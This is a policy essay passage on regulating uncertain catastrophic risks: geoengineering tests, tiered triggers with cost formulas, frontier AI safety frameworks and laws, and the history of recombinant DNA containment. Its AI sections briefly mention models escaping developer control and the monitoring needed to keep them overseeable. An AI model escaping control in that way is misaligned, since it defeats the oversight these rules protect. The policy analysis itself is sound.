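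One of their two main reasons was that the particles change as the cloud builds up. An aircraft can spray a little sulphur into clean air and measure the droplets for a few hours. But in continuous use, new sulphur would enter an existing cloud and make its particles grow. Larger particles reflect less sunlight for their weight, so people would have to spray more, and they could learn how much more only by maintaining a large cloud.

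The other reason is that weather hides small effects. Mount Pinatubo put about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere in 1991, and the planet cooled by about half a degree. Eruptions in 2008 and 2009 added 1.5 and 2 million tonnes, and scientists could not distinguish any effect from ordinary variation. A test large enough to measure might also reduce the summer rains in Africa and Asia, which more than two billion people depend on for food and water. Spraying only over the Arctic would not confine the effects, because in models the cooling spreads as far south as 30 degrees north.

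In *Can we test geoengineering?* (2011), MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues replied that a smaller test could still be informative. They proposed varying the strength of the spraying in a regular pattern and looking for the same pattern in the climate, because a regular pattern is easier to find than a slow change. In a climate model, they dimmed the Sun in cycles of 2 to 64 years and compared the response with natural variation.

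One study found that after a ten-year geoengineering test, with about a tenth of the effect needed to offset a doubling of carbon dioxide, researchers could be 90 per cent confident that the temperature response was no more than 1.5°C above their estimate. Measuring the response to within 25 per cent would take several decades, even with a considerably stronger test, and changes in regional rainfall would be even harder to measure.

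The reason is partly simple statistics. If the weather in different years is independent, the error in the estimate is proportional to:

1 ÷ (*A* × √*T*)

where *A* is the strength of the test and *T* its length. A test half as strong has to last four times as long.

MacMynowski and colleagues also found that a short test could exaggerate the danger to rainfall. Land cools faster than the ocean, which disturbs the monsoon. In their model, the change in Indian rainfall for each degree of global cooling was about six times larger with a 2-year cycle than with a 64-year one. A short test would also miss slow changes in ocean currents.

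Robock, MacMartin and colleagues (2013), in *Studying geoengineering with natural and anthropogenic analogs*, suggest learning from volcanic eruptions and the bright cloud trails that ships leave. Studying these adds no risk, but an eruption is a single brief pulse, so it resembles a short geoengineering test more than decades of continuous spraying.

The reply by MacMynowski and colleagues weakens Robock's claim that only full-scale use would be informative, but the test they discuss would not be contained. They accept that it could accurately be called a small deployment, since it would affect the whole planet. They also don't address how the particles would grow, because they changed the sunlight in their model directly.

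Field trials have so far been much too small to show how the climate would respond. Harvard researchers planned to release at most a couple of kilograms of powder from a balloon and study how it behaved. In 2021 their partners in Sweden cancelled a flight to test the equipment after the indigenous Saami people and environmental groups objected, and Harvard ended the project in 2024 without releasing anything. In 2025 a British government agency, ARIA, announced a programme of about £57 million that included small outdoor experiments. In one, a balloon would carry milligrams of mineral dust into the stratosphere and bring them back so that scientists could see how the dust had aged. That experiment is properly contained, but it tests only one step and can't show how a planet-wide cloud would affect the monsoon.

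Vacuum decay would be even harder to contain, because the expanding bubble would destroy the laboratory and any barrier around it. Physicists cannot make a smaller, safer bubble to study first, so they must rely on theory and evidence from cosmic rays.

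## Rules that tighten with the evidence

Tiered regulation sets out in advance how test results will change what people do. Regulators divide an activity into levels with increasingly strict requirements and choose triggers, the findings or measurements that move the activity from one level to another. American biologists have worked under graded containment levels since the 1970s. AI companies and some governments now use tiers for frontier AI, the most capable current systems, because nobody knows which of them, if any, could cause a catastrophe.

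### Designing the tiers

Designers first have to choose what to measure. It should be a step on the way to the feared harm, and it should be detectable before anyone is hurt. For example, OpenAI's own rules, the Preparedness Framework, include a "Critical" level of hacking ability. According to the company's *Path to Astra*, a model at this level could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A regulator could measure this ability before any attack happened, whereas a count of successful attacks would rise only after someone had been harmed.

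The trigger has to be low enough to leave time to prepare. Suppose that safeguards take six months to build and that the measured ability doubles every four months. By the time the safeguards are ready, the ability will have grown by a factor of:

2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8

The trigger should therefore be no higher than about 35 per cent of the dangerous level.

Each tier's requirements have to reduce the danger that its trigger detects. Protecting a model's files from theft makes sense if people fear that criminals will use the model, but it does little to stop the model from escaping on its own.

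Someone also needs the authority to move an activity up or down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The people who make and check these decisions all belong to OpenAI or its foundation. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

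Finally, the designers have to decide what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. According to the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI took the precaution in February 2026 of treating the model as "High" in hacking ability, the level below "Critical". On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a later model, Astra, might be Critical. After more tests, OpenAI decided on 1 September that Astra was Critical.

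Placing a doubtful case in the higher tier gives the developer, who usually has the best information, a reason to finish the tests. If doubtful cases stay in the lower tier, the developer gains by testing slowly. But the higher tier is a fair default only if the developer knows which test results would move the case to the lower one.

### Where to put the trigger

The right trigger depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, *M* the cost of a miss, and *p* the chance that a system is dangerous. Leaving the system in the lower tier has an expected cost of *pM*, and moving it up has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. These are equal when:

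*p* = *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, regulators should move the system up to stricter rules when the chance of danger is above 10 per cent. If it is 999 times as bad, they should do so when the chance is above 0.1 per cent.

Regulators see a test score, however, and have to work out the probability from it. Suppose that one system in 100 is dangerous. Harmless systems score 40 on average and dangerous ones 60, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. Before the test, the odds of danger are 1 to 99. With these curves, a score of *s* multiplies the odds by *e*^((*s* − 50)/5). If a false alarm costs 1, regulators should move the system up when:

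(1/99) × *e*^((*s* − 50)/5) × *M* > 1

Solving for *s* gives the best trigger:

*s* = 50 + 5 × ln(99/*M*)

| Cost of a miss | Best trigger | Harmless systems moved up | Dangerous systems missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 16 per cent | 16 per cent |
| 990 | 38.5 | 56 per cent | 1.6 per cent |
| 9,900 | 27 | 90 per cent | 0.05 per cent |

Each time the harm from a miss rises tenfold, the trigger falls by 11.5 points. In the last two rows, the trigger is below the average score of a harmless system.

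An unreliable test makes this much worse. If the standard deviation is 20 points instead of 10, the same tenfold rise lowers the trigger by 46 points. When a miss causes a loss of 990, the best trigger is about 4, and 96 per cent of harmless systems exceed it. Moving every system up without testing any would cause an average loss of 0.99 per system. The reliable test reduces this to 0.71, but the unreliable one only to 0.98. When a miss causes a loss of 9,900, the best trigger for the unreliable test is −42. Practically every system exceeds that, so the test is almost useless. For a catastrophic risk, paying for a better test may therefore be more useful than arguing about the threshold.

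Adding a cheap tier between permission and a ban also helps, because protection can start at a much lower chance of danger and the ban at a higher one. In the earlier example of a technology worth 1,000 and a disaster costing 1,000,000, a ban was better than going ahead when the chance of danger was above one in 1,000. Suppose monitoring costs 10 and would prevent half of the disasters. It is then worthwhile when the chance is above one in 50,000. Because monitoring would already prevent half of them, a ban is better than monitoring only when the chance is above about one in 500.

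### A quota for developers who know more

Developers often learn about a technology's dangers before regulators do, and may have little reason to report them honestly. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo ask how to regulate a developer when outsiders don't know whether or how fast it will learn.

In the model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and a developer decides how far to take it. For AI, this might be measured by the amount of computing used in training. The developer and the regulator start with the same belief about whether the technology is harmful, and the developer then learns more in private as it proceeds. For any given belief, the developer wants to go at least as far as the regulator would, perhaps because other people would bear some of the harm. Nobody can undo the development. The regulator can charge the developer based on how far it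 goes, but not based on whether the technology turns out to be harmful, because that may become clear too late or the damage may be more than the developer can pay.

MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a fixed tax with a hard quota gives the regulator the highest expected payoff it can guarantee, however the developer learns. The developer pays a single fee for permission to do the risky research. It can then continue up to the quota without paying more tax, but has to stop there.

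In an invented example, a developer gains 1 from each unit of development if the technology is beneficial and loses 1 if it is harmful. The regulator counts the same gains and losses, plus damage to other people of 0.01*l*² at development level *l* if the technology is harmful. Both think there is a 60 per cent chance that the technology is beneficial. The developer expects to gain 0.2*l*, so without new information it would never choose to stop. The regulator expects a net gain of 0.2*l* − 0.004*l*², which is −20 at level 100 and −3,800 at level 1,000.

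The quota is the level that gives the highest total for the two of them:

0.4*l* − 0.004*l*²

This is highest at level 50. The fee equals the developer's entire expected gain from reaching that level, 0.2 × 50 = 10. The regulator is then guaranteed an expected payoff of at least 10, including the fee.

No other scheme could guarantee the regulator more than 10. The developer might learn nothing, and then the two together can gain at most 10, all of which goes to the regulator under this scheme. The regulator also can't do worse than 10. If the developer gets bad news and stops early, the regulator is better off, because it would have stopped at least as early with the same news. If the developer gets good news, it still has to stop at 50. The developer is always willing to take part, since it can ignore the news and expect to break even.

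A fixed tax on each unit works badly in this example. A tax of 0.1 still leaves the developer with an expected gain of 0.1 per unit, so the developer never stops. A tax of 0.3 prevents the developer from starting, although some development would be worthwhile. A tax that rises steeply enough can work, because it acts much like a quota.

Koh and Sanguanmoo call the main danger "weak optimism". Each step that goes well makes the developer just confident enough to continue, while a regulator with the same information would stop. They think this pattern is natural when harm would come suddenly and on a large scale, as in a pandemic, because the technology looks safe until the disaster happens. Without a quota, the regulator's loss can be unlimited.

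If the regulator is also learning, the quota should change with the regulator's own belief. In the example, a regulator that expected to learn nothing more would set the quota at 300 if it were 80 per cent confident that the technology is beneficial, and at 22 if it were 55 per cent confident. The regulator can't tell whether the developer's willingness to continue comes from strong evidence or weak optimism, so that willingness should not affect the quota, and regulators need their own experts.

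The result depends on assumptions that are doubtful for AI. The model has only one developer, so it leaves out rivals who might ignore the quota. The regulator must be able to measure how far development has gone. The regulator also needs a starting probability, which is what people dispute about a hypothetical risk. In the example, lowering that probability from 60 to 55 per cent cuts the quota by more than half. Like maximin, the method judges each policy by its worst case, so a regulator who knew how developers learn might do better.

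Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their scheme to regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test new products within limits and without all the usual rules. By 2020, more than 50 jurisdictions had set up some form of sandbox for financial technology, and the European Union's AI Act requires member states to set them up for AI.

### The thresholds AI companies set for themselves

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once promised to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. It dropped this pledge in February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, repeats a critic's complaint that the new version "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop". A company has some reason to drop such a pledge if its rivals would carry on, since stopping alone removes only part of the danger. But a threshold provides much less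 protection if crossing it no longer requires anyone to stop.

A model reaches one of Anthropic's remaining thresholds if its help with AI research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met this threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". According to a document dated 9 November and published with Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that model had probably not met it. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible.

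Acting on a forecast gives a company more time to prepare. Anthropic has particular reason to act on forecasts because, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, it admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had not always been quick to notice faster progress. But outsiders can repeat a test more easily than they can check a company's expectations about models it hasn't built.

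In late November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. Before passing each limit, developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards. At the first, they would have to show that people can still monitor what the models are doing. OpenAI gives no numbers for the limits, which could change as safety techniques and human abilities improve.

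It would measure progress mainly by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so a lower figure is better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives figures from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on a logarithmic scale:

| Model or range | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 |
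| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 |

Pachocki lists several weaknesses himself. Developers test on different texts, and perplexity doesn't show which tasks a model can do. A model that reasons step by step before answering can do more without its perplexity falling. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that nobody outside OpenAI can verify the figures, because they come from its own internal code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) still considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. The Vanguard USA found no sign that any other developer had agreed to use it.

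### Laws in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act has a tier for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate a model because of its abilities. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Developers can ask the Commission to reconsider its designation of a model after six months if there are new reasons. Druzin and colleagues object that the Act doesn't directly confront the risk of human extinction, though it does require that some systems can be switched off.

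American states have begun with disclosure. Tam explains in *United States* that California has required large developers since January 2026 to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

Disclosure partly addresses what *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) calls an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that an early rule may lock in a policy that doesn't work, while a late one may leave people exposed. California lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check it. This can produce the measurements that a tiered rule needs. But the rule's triggers must also have consequences, and requiring companies to publish a framework does not establish which finding should stop a model.

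California may add heavier demands. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set out recommendations for the state to write baseline standards and require independent testing at every stage of development. Under them, officials could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The legislature has not yet turned these recommendations into law.

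Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with a much higher bar for stopping a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable risk that it would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger.

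That bar works best for a danger whose mechanism people already understand. A judge could assess evidence that a model helps its users make a known virus. It would be much harder to prove that a model posed a near-term risk of escaping permanently if nobody had seen a model do that. The courts that heard the collider cases had a similar difficulty.

The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since published his own principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei means them as a minimum and opposes a broad override of state laws.

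No federal law on frontier AI had passed by late November. Democrats won large majorities in that month's elections. But Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that President Trump opposes binding rules, and that overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as mandatory incident reports, might get enough votes.

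### How tiered rules fail

People may rewrite a trigger as they approach it, so a revision deserves a close look if it comes shortly before a system would have crossed the old threshold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its framework just after Astra had neared the Critical level. The timing does not prove that OpenAI was loosening the rules. It was also adding monitoring that increased its computing needs by about 20 per cent, and people should revise a rule when they learn that it is wrong.

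Outsiders can check whether a revision loosened the rules by applying the old and new versions to the same model and seeing which requirements have disappeared. They need the old wording for this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps dated earlier versions of the company's safety goals. Keeping the old trigger in force for any model already in testing would be a stronger safeguard.

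Self-assessment is harder to detect because the company may control all the evidence. Signs include models that repeatedly come out just below the threshold and independent evaluators who disagree or can't get access. According to thezvi, METR questioned the method behind one of Anthropic's risk reports but agreed that the risk was low. That agreement is reassuring about this conclusion, but an unsound method could give the wrong answer next time. The Illinois audits may help if auditors examine the tests as well as the paperwork.

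A tier based on a poor proxy misses some dangerous models and covers some harmless ones. Computing power is a convenient trigger because it is easy to measure and known before training ends. But a developer who finds a more efficient method can build a dangerous model below the threshold, while a large model trained only to forecast the weather might exceed it. Regulators should suspect a proxy when models in a lower tier can do what the higher tier was meant to control. They can reduce the problem by using the proxy to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide what developers must do.

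Officials may also never relax a rule, because they could be blamed for a disaster if they loosen it too early but are seldom criticized for keeping a useless one. Signs of this problem are that nobody has ever moved down a tier and that no stated result would allow it. NASA avoided this when it ended the lunar quarantine. A review date helps. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports one in January for Anthropic's six-week delay in developing new models. But the reviewers also need to know what evidence would let them end the restriction.

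### The burden on harmless work

Most of the systems a cautious trigger catches will be harmless. In the example that assigned a loss of 990 to a miss, one system in 100 was dangerous. Among 1,000 systems, regulators would put about 554 harmless ones under tighter rules to catch nearly all of the ten dangerous ones. If the danger does not exist, every system caught is a false alarm. Complying also has a fixed cost, which a large company can pay more easily than a university or a new firm, so the rules may protect the companies they were meant to control.

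Supporters of tiers can reply that the alternative is often a single rule for everyone, which would be too strict for harmless work or too weak for dangerous work. Regulators can also exempt small developers. Anthropic's proposed framework, as Baker Botts describes it, covers only developers of very large models whose yearly income from AI exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Publishing a safety plan costs far less than halting a project, so regulators can require it on weaker evidence.

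This answers much of the objection when the lower tiers are cheap to comply with, but it is less convincing when they are not. Exempting small developers is also risky, because a small laboratory could build something dangerous. The burden also depends on how often regulators use what they learn. If they collect reports for years and never move a harmless activity to a lower tier, even a cheap tier becomes expensive over time and yields nothing useful.

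## Recombinant DNA, where the steps were taken in turn

In the 1970s, biologists who had learned to join genes from different species went through every step in the sequence except preparing a backup. They described a possible danger in 1973 and halted some experiments in 1974. In 1975 and 1976 they set containment levels for the rest. By 1979 they had tested part of the feared mechanism on animals and begun to relax the rules.

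### A gut bacterium with tumour genes

Many bacteria have plasmids, small loops of DNA separate from their main chromosome. To splice a foreign gene into a bacterium, researchers take out a plasmid and cut it open with an enzyme. They cut DNA from another species, such as a frog, with the same kind of enzyme so that the ends fit together. Some of the pieces join the loop, and the researchers put the loop back into a bacterium. Whenever the bacterium divides, it copies the foreign gene along with its own. Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, says the foreign DNA usually makes up less than a thousandth of the bacterium's total DNA.

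Most researchers used *E. coli* because it grows easily and they knew it well. But some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria there. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had planned to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, to bacterial DNA and put it into *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals. Other scientists objected, and Berg gave up the plan in about 1972.

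The feared disaster required several things to happen in turn. A laboratory worker would have to swallow some of the bacteria, which would then have to survive in the gut or pass the plasmid to bacteria already living there. The virus genes would have to get from the bacteria into human cells and cause cancer, and the bacteria would have to spread to other people. Nobody had seen this sequence happen, but bacteria were known to exchange plasmids and the virus was known to cause tumours in animals, so the fear was much more specific than a claim that new organisms might be dangerous.

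There was also some reassuring evidence. Millions of people accidentally received SV40 in the 1950s through contaminated early polio vaccines, and *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) reported no sign that it had harmed them. But that evidence was about the virus itself, not about a gut bacterium that kept copying the virus's genes.

### The voluntary halt

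At a conference in July 1973, scientists voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger. Berg led the resulting committee. By then other researchers were asking for plasmids so they could do the tumour-virus experiment he had abandoned. "I was really shocked," he told Time in *Doomsday*.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published on 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They also advised care in splicing other animal DNA into bacteria, but didn't ask anyone to stop.

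The 1974 halt had no fixed end date, unlike the pause requested in the 2023 open letter on AI. It was to last until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. Either was enough, so scientists could resume work behind good barriers without first settling whether the danger was real. Berg and colleagues also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much American medical research, to oversee experiments on the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year.

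Berg and colleagues described the risk as "potential rather than demonstrated" and accepted that some worthwhile experiments might never take place. Many scientists protested. Nobody could enforce the halt worldwide, but the National Library of Medicine says in *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* that it was "universally observed".

### Asilomar

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) counts 52 foreign scientists, 16 representatives of the press and four attorneys among them. They had to decide whether to end the halt, which had lasted seven months.

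They agreed that most of the work should go ahead behind barriers that matched the estimated risk. In the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg and four colleagues set out four levels of risk, from minimal to high. At the lowest, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at work. At the highest, they worked behind air locks and showered on leaving. Protection was to be strictest at the beginning and change as people learned more.

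Some experiments remained off limits. Researchers were not to splice toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs, or to grow more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

The participants also realised that researchers could build a barrier into the organism itself, by crippling the bacteria so that they could not survive outside a laboratory. The organisers expected this to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude", but said researchers must test the crippled bacteria rigorously before relying on them.

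Their statement lists things nobody knew, such as how long laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab and whether bacteria carrying animal DNA could infect animals. They wanted scientists to study these questions before anyone used the technique on a large scale.

### How an experiment got its level

An NIH advisory committee first met the day after Asilomar. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, released the resulting guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the abstract of NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*.

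The guidelines set four levels of physical containment. P1 was ordinary good practice, as in a hospital laboratory that grows germs from patients. P2 added safety cabinets for some tasks. In a P3 laboratory, air flowed inwards so that germs would not drift out. In a P4 laboratory, researchers handled everything through gloves fixed to airtight cabinets.

The three levels of biological containment were labelled EK, after *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain that does not normally settle in the human gut. EK1 meant ordinary K-12 with suitable plasmids or viruses to carry the foreign DNA. At EK2, researchers had to weaken the system until no more than one in 100 million copies of a marker gene survived outside the laboratory. EK3 required tests in animals to confirm the same result.

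A calculation shows why scale mattered. Suppose an accident releases 1,000 bacteria, and the one in 100 million limit applies to each of them. The expected number of survivors is:

10³ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁵

The chance that anything survives is then about one in 100,000. But 10 litres of dense culture could contain about 10¹³ bacteria, and spilling it would leave about 100,000 survivors. So a biological barrier that works well for a splash on the bench may be useless for an industrial tank.

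To find the required level, a researcher first looked up where the foreign DNA came from. The strictest rules generally applied to "shotgun" experiments, in which someone cut up all of an organism's DNA and inserted the pieces without knowing what each one did. Singer gives these requirements, among others:

| Source of the DNA | Containment required |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
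| Plants | P2 and EK1 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates, such as frogs | P2 and EK2 |
| Birds | P3 and EK2 |
| Primates | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |
| Animal viruses | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |

Experiments with primate DNA needed the strictest precautions because that DNA was the most likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people, or genes that would act in the human body.

The researcher then adjusted the level. If someone purified a bird gene to 99 per cent and showed that it contained nothing harmful, the requirement fell by one step, to P2 and EK2 or P3 and EK1. This gave researchers a reason to find out what they were handling. Nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval by January 1977, so work with primate or animal-virus DNA usually required one of the few P4 laboratories.

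NIH admitted that its confidence in these levels "rests essentially upon the judgment of scientists". It did not calculate any of them from a probability of disaster. The ranking was still useful, because people could agree that unknown monkey DNA was riskier than a known bird gene without agreeing on how risky either was.

Federal agencies enforced the guidelines, which were not law, by making them a condition of research funding, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) explained. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, some meant to extend the rules to private companies, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

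### A city and a judge

The guidelines did not satisfy everyone. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT. The council appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and the owner of a heating oil business. According to Talbot, none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions.

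This is better evidence for citizens' panels than the examples Cremer and Kemp give, because the danger was unproven. The board didn't panic or demand a proof of safety that nobody could provide. But it was one small group, in a city with two famous universities, and it started with rules that scientists had already written.

NIH planned to test the feared mechanism by putting DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes cancer in mice, into bacteria at Fort Detrick in Maryland. In May 1977 a lawsuit on behalf of a child who lived nearby sought to stop the work. NIH agreed to wait until it had finished its environmental review, so safety concerns delayed an experiment meant to measure the risk.

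In *Mack v. Califano* (1978), a judge of the US District Court for the District of Columbia let the experiment proceed. He said courts could check only whether an agency had taken a "hard look" at the environmental consequences, and found that NIH had. The plaintiff also had to show that he was likely to suffer irreparable harm, and could not. Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider later faced a similar obstacle, but their case failed before any American court had examined the evidence. In *Mack*, the judge could at least review the precautions because the government was running the experiment.

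### The polyoma experiments

Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin, Mark Israel, Hardy Chan and their colleagues carried out the polyoma tests and published the results in 1979. Polyoma was a sensible choice because it infects mice very easily and a blood test for antibodies reveals the infection. It also doesn't appear to infect people, so an escape would have been less dangerous than with SV40. The researchers used a P4 laboratory and an EK2 strain designed to die outside it, as the guidelines required for an animal virus.

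The researchers inserted the complete set of polyoma genes into plasmids and into a virus that infects bacteria. They fed some mice live bacteria containing the plasmids and injected others with them, in much larger numbers than a worker would swallow by accident. The mice did not become infected. The plasmid DNA was not infectious by itself either, but the polyoma DNA could still infect mice once the researchers cut it back out. This showed that the virus genes were intact and that the test could detect an infection.

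The results were less reassuring when the bacterial virus carried two copies of the polyoma genes joined end to end. Injecting it could then give mice polyoma infections, probably because an animal cell can rebuild one complete virus from two adjacent copies. The danger therefore depended on how the researchers joined the DNA as well as which genes they used.

The value of a negative result depends on the dose. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30 mice each eat a billion bacteria and none becomes infected. If each bacterium has the same small, independent chance of infecting a mouse, the 95 per cent upper bound on that chance is:

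3 ÷ (30 × 10⁹) = 10⁻¹⁰

This is a very strong limit for only 30 mice. But if infection depends mainly on the mouse, for instance because a few have weak immune systems, the test amounts to only 30 trials. Up to about 10 per cent of mice might be susceptible without any appearing in the sample.

The researchers also tested hamsters, because polyoma can cause tumours in them. The historian Susan Wright, whose criticisms Grist reports, says the weakened bacteria gave some animals tumours and that NIH played this down. In her account, a transcript of a planning meeting shows scientists rejecting tests with known germs partly for political reasons. One scientist called it "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Those remarks are a good reason to ask whether the scientists chose an easy test. But Wright's complaint that no major journal published the disturbing results needs qualifying, since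 the hamster study appeared in *Science* in September 1979.

Even a perfect result would have addressed only part of the original fear. The scientists tested one virus, polyoma, in a few kinds of laboratory animal. They did not test whether a hardier strain of *E. coli* would pick up the genes and spread among people for years. Their experiments also could not show much about bacteria that made a toxin or a hormone, because those could do harm without any DNA leaving the bacterium.

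### How the rules loosened

NIH had begun to reconsider the guidelines well before the polyoma team published. In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. If they were right, one step needed for the feared disaster could not happen, whichever genes the bacteria carried.

NIH then took about 18 months to change the rules. It published two sets of proposals and held public hearings. It mailed the second set to more than 2,500 people and received 170 responses. The new guidelines, which came out on 22 December 1978, lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted the least worrying ones.

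They also made further changes easier, so useless rules were less likely to stay in force. Anyone could propose a revision, and NIH would publish it for comment at least 30 days before the advisory committee discussed it in public. The committee then voted, and an official made the decision. NIH revised the guidelines about every three months until at least 1982, mostly by exempting more experiments and lowering containment levels.

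The timing weakens the claim that the animal tests led to the relaxation. The first large revision came before the polyoma team published, although NIH officials may already have known some of the results. Talbot says only that risk experiments provided part of the scientific support for the changes. Expert knowledge of *E. coli* and several years of uneventful work seem to have mattered at least as much.

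Every institution that receives NIH money for this kind of research must still follow NIH's rules, according to the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026). Some experiments still need NIH's approval before they start, including deliberate transfers of drug resistance, which Berg and colleagues put on their list in 1974.

### Did the process work?

Supporters of the precautions can point out that scientists stopped the most worrying experiments before anyone was hurt, and that most research resumed within months. By 1983, thousands of laboratories had made millions of bacterial clones with foreign DNA without any demonstrated harm, and bacteria were producing human insulin. But this record cannot show that the precautions were needed, because a harmless technology would also have caused no harm without them.

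Some critics conclude that the fear was baseless. In 1977 The Harvard Crimson's *Darwin, Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain* questioned the assumption behind much of the alarm about novel organisms. A laboratory bacterium that has to copy useless foreign genes would probably compete poorly with the well-adapted bacteria already in the gut. By 1978 the American Society for Microbiology was telling the court in *Mack v. Califano* that the guidelines were stricter than necessary.

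The critics were probably right about the danger, but that does not make the halt a mistake, because in 1974 scientists lacked evidence that they later obtained easily. Caution also had drawbacks. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who warned at an earlier meeting at Asilomar that safety precautions would mean fewer grants and slower progress against cancer, and argued that scientists should accept some risk. His argument is strong where the risk falls on a few willing laboratory workers, but much weaker for an epidemic. The seven-month halt seems a reasonable way to have found out which kind of danger it was. The strict rules that remained after the Falmouth workshop are harder to justify.

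Another criticism is that the scientists' discussion was too narrow. Many people outside the laboratories worried less about an escaped bacterium than about someone redesigning human beings. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, which compares the German and American debates, quotes a 1975 *New York Times* article that mentioned "armies of obedient slaves". The researchers had quite different aims, and the Asilomar recommendations were about containment. The narrow agenda made agreement possible, because experiments can show whether a bacterium survives in a gut but can't settle whether it is right to alter human heredity. It also left the wider questions for others to answer. In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) compare Asilomar, which individual scientists organised, with the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between governments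 that took effect a month later.

The scientists were also judging the risks of research they wanted to continue, and the first NIH advisory committee consisted entirely of scientists. One member, Rowe, later helped to run the polyoma tests. NIH added two non-scientists in 1976, and in 1978 it enlarged the committee to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes or the environment. The scientists' interest in continuing is a good reason to distrust reassurances from them alone, but it can't explain why they asked for the halt. The Cambridge board, which had no such interest, also reached much the same conclusion.

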